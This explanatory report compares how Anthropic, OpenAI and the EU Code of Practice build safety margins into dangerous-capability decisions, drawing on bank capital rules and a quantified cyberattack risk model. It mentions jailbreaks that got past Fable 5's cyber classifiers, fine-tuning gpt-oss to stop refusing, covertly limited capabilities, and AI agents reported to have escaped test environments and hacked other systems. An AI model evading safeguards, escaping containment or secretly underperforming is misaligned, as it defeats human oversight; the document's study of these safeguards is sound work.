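Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, a model counted as having crossed a danger threshold unless staff could show that it was far enough below. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 safeguards (ASL-3) without having established that the model needed them. OpenAI made a similar choice two months later. Both developers had unclear test results and acted as if the worse interpretation were true, so they put the margin for error in their safeguards instead of their risk estimates.

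### The trial behind the Claude Opus 4 decision

A model crosses Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold for weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic focused on biological weapons because a pandemic could do the most damage.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report released with the model, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans.

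| Group | Average score | Uplift over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1x |
| With Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released alongside Opus 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70x |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53x |

In its threat analysis, Anthropic considered an uplift of 2.8x or less an acceptable risk and an uplift of 5x or more a significant additional risk. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory, so a given uplift in planning is less alarming than the same uplift in laboratory work. Anthropic still used similar thresholds for the planning exercise to be conservative.

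Opus 4 was therefore about a tenth below the lower line. Anthropic decided that this was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3, and the small size of the trial supports that decision. If the ± figures are standard deviations among about nine people per group, the uplift for Opus 4 has a standard error of roughly 0.47. Adding one standard error, as the bank does in the default-rate example, gives 3.0x, which is over the line. On that reading, Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under its ordinary level 2 safeguards, is more than three standard errors below the line. If the ± figures are themselves standard errors, the trial provides much weaker evidence, and even Sonnet 4 is only about one standard error below the line.

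Danger could not be ruled out partly because of the model itself and partly because the trial had too few participants. With the same spread of scores, the trial would have needed about 75 people per group to distinguish 2.53x from 2.8x with 95 percent confidence.

The trial also could not have produced the 5x result. The control group averaged 25 percent, so even perfect scores would have shown an uplift of only 4x. The trial could help Anthropic clear a model or fail to clear it, but it could hardly prove that a model was dangerous.

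Other tests gave mixed results. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned Opus 4 over three days and found substantially greater risk in some parts of the process, though the model still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. On one of two long virology tasks, it scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of ASL-3 capability. It scored 0.72 on the other, in the middle range that called for more testing. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the alarm threshold of 27, and earlier Claude models had done so on 18. Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into the real world.

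The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, listed one human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for the other six.

### What Anthropic imposed and when it could stop

In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explains that, before it knew the test results, it had decided to use ASL-3 protections for its next leading model. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was below the threshold, but its successors would probably soon come close. The company wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and expected to have to debug them in use. It also observed that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to tell which side it is on.

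The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' messages and Claude's replies and block a narrow class of content about biological weapons. Anthropic paid outside researchers to look for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences. It also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Two people must approve access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and limits on outgoing data slow any copying.

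Anthropic described the extra computation as moderate but gave no figure. It expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests, though only in a narrow range of traffic, and it let vetted organisations apply for exemptions.

Anthropic was still testing Opus 4 when it released the model, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused about how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. Users would notice no difference in the safeguards, but Anthropic could reverse a provisional activation by finishing its tests. A finding that the model had crossed the threshold would have been harder to take back.

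### OpenAI's treatment of ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, the Preparedness Framework, classes a model as High capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run programs for a user. OpenAI said in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the product met this definition, but would treat it as High as a precaution.

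The tests showed modest progress. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human expert. It scored higher than any other OpenAI model at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but lower than the median expert. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, tested it on ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature. The agent answered four, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly speed up the work of people with laboratory experience, but that beginners would still need practical skills.

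OpenAI was cautious because its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and it argued that a series of small improvements could carry a model over the threshold even though each looked minor. For example, ten successive improvements of 10 percent multiply to 2.6x, but a developer that compares each model only with the one before would never see a gain of more than 10 percent.

Two layers of monitoring now covered all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model judged whether the content was dangerous. OpenAI published the error rates of both, and this is one of the few cases where such errors have been measured. The classifier caught 96 percent of biology content, but about a quarter of what it flagged was not about biology. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 84 percent of the dangerous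 material, and about 35 percent of what it flagged was acceptable. Everyday requests are easier to judge than these examples, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary user would be blocked. OpenAI said it had chosen to catch more dangerous requests even though this meant stopping some safe ones.

Fortune (2025) quoted a public comment by Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such protections, even though nobody could say for sure that it would help a novice. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised the classification in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers. But *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the system card, criticized OpenAI's standard for protecting a High model from theft as so vague that outsiders could not disprove a claim to have met it. The value of the precaution depends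 on the safeguards it triggers, and the security was much harder to examine than the monitoring figures.

### Fine-tuning a model to find its worst case

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download, modify and run. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor or ban its users, and other people can train it to stop refusing requests. OpenAI therefore couldn't use the fallback it had used for ChatGPT Agent, and had to decide whether the models would be dangerous if someone removed their protections.

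In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified OpenAI's larger open-weight model themselves to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to comply with harmful requests, trained it further in biology and, separately, in hacking, and repeated the danger tests. OpenAI did not release the modified versions.

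The model almost entirely stopped refusing. The modified version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on all the others. On SecureBio's tests it was about level with o3, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The extra training in hacking barely improved its scores. In simulated attacks on whole networks, neither the modified model nor o3 succeeded without hints. OpenAI had classed o3 as below High. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it reported that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, had concluded that the modified model did not reach High either.

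This deals with weak elicitation better than adding a guessed factor. The team tried to bring the elicitation shortfall e, as used for Anthropic's headroom, down to 1 by putting in as much effort as a determined attacker would. This differs from taking the worst case over a set of probability models because the team varied the attacker's effort, not the assumptions about how harm occurs.

But the method finds the worst result that one team achieved, which can be less dangerous than the true worst case. Wallace and colleagues listed several ways they might have fallen short. Their specialist training data was limited, their tools were basic, and they did not restore the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. They also left the rival open-weight models unmodified, but this erred on the side of caution because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous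 by comparison than it was.

The comparison with o3 is the weakest part of the argument. OpenAI had written only weeks earlier that its previous models were on the cusp of High, and o3 was the main model it compared ChatGPT Agent with. A modified model about as capable as o3 may also have been near the High threshold, and nobody had measured how far below it the model was. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High because it might have been, but released gpt-oss because the tests indicated that it was not. Releasing gpt-oss arguably called for the larger margin, since OpenAI could withdraw an online service but not millions of downloaded copies.

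The defence of the release is that OpenAI had already built in a large margin by assuming an attacker with OpenAI's own best training methods. Other open-weight models also scored at or near gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so the release added little. Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on this second argument for long, because a series of releases that each add little can still bring open models to a dangerous level.

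### Routing requests away from Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model's abilities had increased so much. It instead gave access to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic said its scaling policy did not require this restriction, so the precaution was voluntary.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Customers with special approval could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic treated the underlying model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it had not reached the next threshold, which concerns novel weapons. That judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

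Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, the company said it was no longer certain that this was enough, because models had become better at real scientific work and well-resourced groups might try to exploit them. It therefore sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and told users when this happened. It did the same with requests about cyberattacks and suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities. Fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved a switch, but a biologist would have encountered one almost constantly, so the average doesn't show how much the policy affected the users it restricted most.

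In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless. It called the range of harmless requests they catch a "safety margin", and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This buffer is like a bank's margin of conservatism, because Anthropic starts blocking requests before the point where its best estimate says harm begins. Anthropic can count the requests it diverts and sample them to estimate how many were harmless, but it can't count the attacks that a narrower margin would have let through.

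The safeguards changed several times within three months, in both directions:

- At launch Anthropic had secretly limited how well Fable 5 could help with AI research. After researchers accused it of sabotage, it abandoned the secrecy on June 10, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.
- On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on both models, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.
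- When the model returned, a new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.
- In August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) it reported that this cut biology-related switches by about 85 percent in testing. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

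Some precautions also cost users money. Anthropic charges customers for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model answers, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with the fewest false alarms. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point.

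### The comparison with a bank's standardised charge

A bank may use its own model to set its capital requirement only while the model passes its supervisor's tests. Under the Basel Committee's current market-risk rules, a trading desk whose losses exceed its model's 99 percent figure on more than twelve days in a year has to use the standardised method instead. If the bank's model gives $60 million and the standardised method gives $100 million, the desk needs $40 million more capital. At the extra cost used earlier, 7 cents per dollar, that is $2.8 million a year. A desk that can't show its risk estimate is right pays this even if the estimate is right.

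Anthropic and OpenAI both put the burden of proof on ruling out danger, so an inconclusive test leads to stronger safeguards. These cost the developer money and annoy its customers, which gives it a reason to test better. The safeguards serve some of the purposes that capital serves for a bank. They limit exposure and make dangerous capabilities more expensive to offer, but they would not pay for the damage if they failed.

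Unlike a bank, Anthropic controls its own fallback. Regulators write the standardised method and calibrate it on industry-wide market data, so a bank can neither soften it nor choose when it applies. Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 standard, decided that Opus 4 should come under it, and judged whether its own measures satisfied it. There is also no record of past losses on which to calibrate the standard. Anthropic instead has evidence of how hard its safeguards are to break. For Fable 5, outside testers in a bug bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Nobody knows how to convert those hours of attacker effort into a probability of catastrophe.

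Banks and Anthropic differ just as much in how they leave the fallback. A trading desk returns to its own model after a year of results shows that the model works. Anthropic can lift ASL-3 when it concludes that a model is below the threshold, and it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter after its own tests and advice from internal and external experts. Anthropic may be right in both cases, but it does not need anyone's permission to make these changes.

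A standardised charge is also meant to be the expensive option for a bank, but a developer's fallback may not be expensive for the developer. Anthropic wrote that the alternative to Fable 5's broad biology filter was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. The filter let the company start selling the model sooner, and much of the burden fell on biologists. Users as a whole probably benefited, but developers given this choice will tend to prefer a filter to a delay, even when the delay would be safer.

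The export controls of June 2026 are the closest parallel here to a bank supervisor's intervention, because an outside authority distrusted the company's safeguards and imposed a harsher restriction within three days of launch. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and by then Anthropic had trained the new classifier. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

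Unlike a bank's multiplier, which rises by a published amount with each exception, the government's response followed no published scale. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Such a scale could eventually tie safeguards to the severity of a jailbreak, as the table of exceptions ties a bank's multiplier to its number of exceptions, provided that someone other than the developers applied it.

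### If no new model can be ruled out

Critics can object that the rule will soon stop distinguishing between models, because as models improve, developers will be unable to rule out danger for any of the leading ones. They are already running out of useful tests. Epoch AI, a research group, found that most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk had rapidly saturated, with models scoring close to the maximum. Anthropic said the virology test it used for Opus 4 was also saturated, and even the previous model had beaten the human experts on it.

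OpenAI's wording has already become routine. Its system card for GPT-5, the next major model after ChatGPT Agent, repeated almost word for word that OpenAI had no definitive evidence and was taking a precautionary approach. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that by March 2026 OpenAI had extended its High safeguards to cybersecurity for a general-purpose model. If every new model gets the same label, people can't use the label to tell which models deserve more worry, and a developer may stop paying for the expensive trials that could distinguish them.

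The rule can be useful even if it treats every model the same. Many banks use the standardised method for everything, and it still makes them hold capital. If every leading model might help someone build a weapon, the rule should require safeguards for all of them. The rule did separate Opus 4 from Sonnet 4 when Anthropic released them together. Above the first threshold, developers can still decide how wide a filter's margin should be and who gets unrestricted access, and judge whether the next threshold is near. For example, Anthropic could confidently rule out its level 4 for Opus 4.

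That reply is convincing for models that a developer runs on its own computers, as long as there are always stronger safeguards to fall back on. It is less convincing at the higher thresholds, where Anthropic has said that one company may be unable to achieve the strongest security alone. It fails for open-weight models, because the only fallback is not to release them. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and called for new methods to prevent users from training a model for particular tasks. Until such methods work, a developer that applied the rule consistently would have to withhold the weights of any model it could not clear.

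## The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decided for themselves whether to leave a safety margin and how large to make it. Companies that build the most capable models can now sign an EU code that requires one. The European Commission published this General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on July 10, 2025, as a way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, which reproduces the text.

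Companies may decline to sign the Code, but they must still obey the Act. Signing brings a "presumption of conformity". According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, this means regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the law, which spares it some paperwork and legal uncertainty. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

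### What the margin has to cover

A company that signs the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It estimates the probability and severity of each, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". Measure 4.1 requires the company to define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of model capability. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. The company must explain in its framework how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it must incorporate a "safety margin" into that decision.

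The margin has to be appropriate for the risk and allow for uncertainty about three things:

- The sources of the risk may change. The Code's example is a model that becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong. Testers may have drawn out too little of the model's ability, and the company should also consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".
- The safeguards may fail, because people circumvent them, switch them off or subvert them.

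This is broader than Anthropic's sixfold buffer, which allowed for growth between tests and weak elicitation but not for failing safeguards.

The phrase about historical accuracy comes closest to bank practice. It calls for a basic form of backtesting, in which a developer checks how its earlier assessments turned out and takes the results into account in its next decision. But the Code doesn't specify how many past assessments a company should examine, who judges whether they were right, or how much a given error should add to the margin. It gives no number, formula or minimum for the margin. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. To decide how large a margin to leave, a company must therefore look at what other companies do.

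The Code at least generates the records that a real backtest would need. In its framework, each company must estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It must send the unredacted framework to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, and keep its evaluation results for at least ten years after a model's release. Officials could eventually compare the forecast dates with the actual ones.

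The margin has practical consequences under Measure 4.2, which lets a signatory proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the signatory can foresee that they soon won't be, it must strengthen the safeguards and then repeat the assessment before going further. It can also hold back, restrict or recall the model.

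Under Measure 7.2, the company must describe its margins in a Model Report to the AI Office, along with the conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The report is normally due by the day of release. The company may send the full version up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must provide an interim report that includes the margins. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report every six months. It has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary does not have to include the margins.

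### The European Banking Authority's three categories

The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes common guidance for bank supervisors across the EU. Its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017) cover how banks use their own records to estimate the probability that a borrower defaults (PD) and the share of the loan that the bank then loses (LGD).

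A bank first corrects any error whose direction it knows, raising or lowering the estimate to reach its best estimate. It then adds a margin of conservatism for three categories of remaining uncertainty. Category A covers flaws in data and method, such as missing default dates. Category B covers changes that the data do not reflect, such as looser lending standards or a new insolvency law. Category C covers general estimation error, which the bank measures by the spread of its statistical estimate.

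In the earlier default-rate example, the 0.3 points for missing records belong to category A and the standard error of 0.44 points to category C. If the bank has also relaxed its lending standards recently, it might add 0.2 points under category B. The guidelines require it to add all three amounts to its best estimate of 2 percent, which gives 2.94 percent. Adding them in full is cautious. If the amounts were standard errors of independent mistakes, the combined error would be only about 0.57 points instead of 0.94, because independent mistakes rarely all point the same way.

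| Bank's category | What it covers | Closest part of the Code's margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | Flaws in data and method | Weak elicitation and other flaws in the assessment |
| B | Changes that past data do not reflect | Capability gains after the assessment |
| C | General estimation error | Historical accuracy of similar assessments, loosely |
| None | | Safeguards that people circumvent, deactivate or subvert |

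The match with category A is good, but the methods differ. A bank following the EBA's procedure would first raise a weakly elicited score by the amount it expects the score to fall short, then add a margin for its doubts about that correction. The Code puts both into one margin, so a company could call an adjustment conservative even if it only raises the estimate to the most likely value.

The Code's counterpart to Category C is weaker, because a developer can calculate the sampling error of a test score but not the error in its estimate of the harm.

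The EBA's scheme has no separate category for safeguards. The closest equivalent is collateral, which reduces a bank's loss when a borrower defaults and so lowers the bank's estimate of that loss. Past recoveries are a fair guide to future ones, but a filter's past success is a less reliable guide to its future success because attackers study the filter and change their methods.

The EBA doesn't set the size of the margin either, but it requires the bank to quantify a margin for each category, and the margin for category C must be greater than zero. The bank must list every deficiency, report the three margins separately and plan how to fix the underlying flaws. Margins A and B can fall to zero once the bank has fixed those flaws, which gives it a reason to improve its data. The Code has no equivalent requirements.

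Supervisors wanted such detail in order to reduce "unjustified variability" in the results of banks' models, according to the EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment of defaulted assets* (2017), a summary page for the same project. Three British lenders' associations, the BBA, BSA and CML, supported most of the categories in the draft but not the detailed process for quantifying them. The EBA nevertheless kept the requirement to quantify.

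### One test score under different margins

Suppose a developer's framework places the next risk tier at 60 successes on a set of 100 hacking tasks. If its model solves 52, the safety margin determines whether the developer treats the model as having reached that tier.

A fixed margin might add 5 points to every score, and a percentage margin might add 20 percent. A margin based on past error requires knowing how far off earlier scores were. Suppose the company retested five earlier models with better tools, months after their release, and found that the original scores had been too low by 2, 3, 4, 6 and 11 points. It could then add the average shortfall, 5.2 points, or the largest, 11.

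| Margin | Score the company acts on | Has the model reached the tier at 60? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | No |
| Fixed, 5 points | 57 | No |
| Percentage, 20 percent | 62.4 | Yes |
| Average past shortfall, 5.2 points | 57.2 | No |
| Largest past shortfall, 11 points | 63 | Yes |
| EBA-style sum | 65.8 | Yes |

For the last row, the company corrects the score by the average shortfall to get a best estimate of 57.2. It then adds 3.6 points for the spread of the five shortfalls and 5.0 points for the sampling error of a 100-task test. The spread may already include some of the sampling error, so the result may be too high.

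The fixed margin of 5 points covers only one standard error of the test, leaving no allowance for weak elicitation or later improvements. The percentage margin adds 4 points to a score of 20 and 10.4 points to a score of 52, so it conveniently grows as the model approaches the tier. However, nobody has shown that errors in such tests grow in proportion to the score, and at a score of 90 the adjusted figure would exceed the maximum of 100.

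Only the margins based on past error change with evidence. If the company elicits its models better, later shortfalls will be smaller and the margin can shrink. But five results are very few. Even if the next model is typical of the earlier ones, its shortfall has a one-in-six chance of exceeding the largest of the five. The company would need 99 past results to reduce that chance to one in a hundred, and by then the early results would be of little use for predicting the latest model's shortfall.

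None of these figures covers the safeguards. If the company believes that its filters let through 1 percent of dangerous requests and the true figure is 3 percent, three times as many get through as it expected, whatever the model scored on the hacking tasks. To cover that error, the company would need a separate margin on the failure rate, based on how often people have broken its earlier filters.

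A company could plausibly defend any of these margins on the score as "appropriate", and with two of them it could treat the model as below the tier.

### What the signatories have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 as the public summary of its EU framework, uses the Code's own vocabulary. It commits the company to "incorporate appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, but it does not specify how large these margins should be. Its one example is the practice OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Agent, of treating a model as over a threshold when staff cannot rule out that it is.

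That margin is large when it applies, since it moves a model up a whole tier, but it depends on staff admitting that they are unsure. The example implies no margin for a model they judge to be clearly below the threshold. OpenAI also treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use. This gets the direction of the error right, but it doesn't show how far above that bound the model's true capability might lie. Management makes the final judgement, since OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises and the company's leadership may accept the remaining risk (Samadi 2026, *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*).

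Google DeepMind's "safety buffer" still has no stated size, and it mainly covers capability growth between assessments. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows it to move an alert threshold that a model has reached if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level. Anthropic previously had a similar rule for rewriting an alert that had been triggered.

For safeguards, Google DeepMind relies on a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, based partly on what other companies' models can already do. The Code's margin is supposed to allow for the safeguards failing, and comparing models doesn't help with that.

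Since January 2026, Anthropic has used a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's AI transparency law and what it described in the framework's announcement as "other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, so dropping the sixfold buffer from that policy doesn't by itself show that Anthropic has no margin under the Code. The announcement lists the risks covered, capability tiers, mitigations, protection of model weights and incident response, but mentions no safety margin. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares five companies' frameworks with Measure 4.1 and quotes Anthropic's 2025 policy as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Without a specific threshold, a company has nothing definite from which to measure a margin.

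In the most detailed independent assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. The median overall score was 18 percent, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent.

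| Signatory | Overall score | Score for risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |

All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and a safety margin means little if the limit is unclear.

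xAI shows what can happen to a limit that does have a number. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations.

These scores should be treated with some caution. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework, and one of the researchers gave feedback on the Code. They graded the companies' published documents, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. They assessed Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy instead of its compliance framework, and OpenAI's 2026 framework came out after their assessment. Companies may well have given the AI Office figures in their Model Reports that outsiders cannot see.

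METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written a sample framework to help companies follow the Code. Under this framework, developers apply safety margins "based on uncertainty levels". Uncertainty is the right basis for the margin, but a company still has to decide how large the margin should be for a given level of uncertainty.

### What the Commission can enforce

The Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and restrict or recall a model (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) doubts that these fines will deter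 companies that already spend far more than they earn.

These powers do not include setting the size of a margin. A bank supervisor that distrusts a model can raise the bank's requirement by 1.5 percentage points and let it keep lending, but nothing in Measure 4.1 lets the Commission order a developer to use a margin of 10 points instead of 5.

The Commission could instead argue that a margin is too small to be "appropriate", so the company has not followed the Code and loses the presumption that it complies with the law. To fine the company, the Commission would still have to show that it had broken the Act, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't mention a margin. The Commission could also threaten to restrict a model until the company adds safeguards, which would in practice enlarge the buffer through negotiation. That threat is so drastic that the Commission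 will probably use it rarely, whereas a supervisory add-on is easier to use because it can be small.

The first formal cases may come soon. On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked both companies how they test and contain their models. It also reported that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the Act. AI Frontiers had noted in 2025 that the Act also does not regulate models that a company uses only for its own research. The investigations may therefore have to settle what the law covers before anyone examines the size of a safety margin.

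### Whether the margin should have a number

The best reason to leave the margin open is that nobody yet knows how large it should be. Companies use different tests and draw their tiers in different places, so a uniform 10-point margin would be strict for one and trivial for another. It would also encourage companies to choose tests on which their models stay 10 points clear. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 scaling policy that it could not specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, and conceded that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good assessment. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of SaferAI describes the Code as "outcome focused", which leaves companies room to find better methods.

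Banking gives this view some support. The EBA has left the size of the margin to each bank, and has since proposed a simpler way to calculate it, according to slides by the consultancy iason. The Code may also become stricter without amendment. If one signatory published a well-founded margin, the others would find it harder to defend having none, because "appropriate" refers to best practice.

The same definition can also weaken the requirement, because if no signatory quantifies its margin, leaving it unquantified is the best practice. A company could then meet the wording of Measure 4.1 with a margin of one point, or with a paragraph explaining that its judgement was cautious.

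Timing makes this worse, because the Code doesn't require a company to fix the size of its margin before it sees the test results. CSET sees the risk tiers as valuable mainly because companies must define them beforehand and so can't change their tolerance just before a release. But the developer whose model scored 52 could choose the 5-point margin after the test and release the model, although a 20 percent margin would have stopped it. AI Frontiers contrasts this with US aviation, where the regulator requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An aircraft maker can argue about whether it meets that limit but can't choose a different one.

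Aviation can use such a figure because it has a long record of flights, which AI developers lack. But the critics are right that an unquantified margin hardly constrains a company. The EBA's method avoids both problems. It prescribes no size but requires each bank to state its number, show how it was calculated and keep the parts separate. The AI Office could issue guidance asking signatories to do the same, and add that they must choose their method before testing begins. The experts who led the drafting recommended that the AI Office issue guidance on how to comply, and that the Commission review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

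The AI Office is also the only body that receives every signatory's Model Reports, so it can see whether two companies with similar models and similar tests leave very different margins. The experts thought the office would need far more people for such work, and backed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

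## Margins and worst cases in a quantified model of AI-enabled cyberattacks

A developer can add 20 percent to a hacking score, as in the example of the model that solved 52 tasks, but adding a margin to the harm itself requires an estimate of that harm. SaferAI, the nonprofit whose staff graded the companies' frameworks, made the fullest public attempt to produce one in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks. The result is a probability distribution of annual losses in dollars, and banks apply their margins to the same kind of distribution.

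### From a hacking test to dollars a year

The team began by choosing which attacks to model. It described each one by attacker, target and method, which allowed 560 combinations, and kept nine that were realistic, mostly common in the past and likely to change with AI. They range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a state hacking unit that steals missile designs. In each scenario the yearly loss is a product of four factors:

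loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step in an attack. The team took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. The table gives the steps for one scenario, in which gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. The figures assume no help from AI.

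| Step | Most likely chance of success | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Controlling the malware remotely | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
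| Encrypting files and disabling backups | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the probabilities in the middle column gives a 6.4 percent chance that an attempt succeeds. The team assumed that ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year and that each success causes about $0.8 million of damage, most of it the victim's recovery costs, for a yearly loss of $102 million. An outside specialist reviewed each scenario. To test whether reviewers would catch mistakes, the team changed three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one of them, and he objected to all three.

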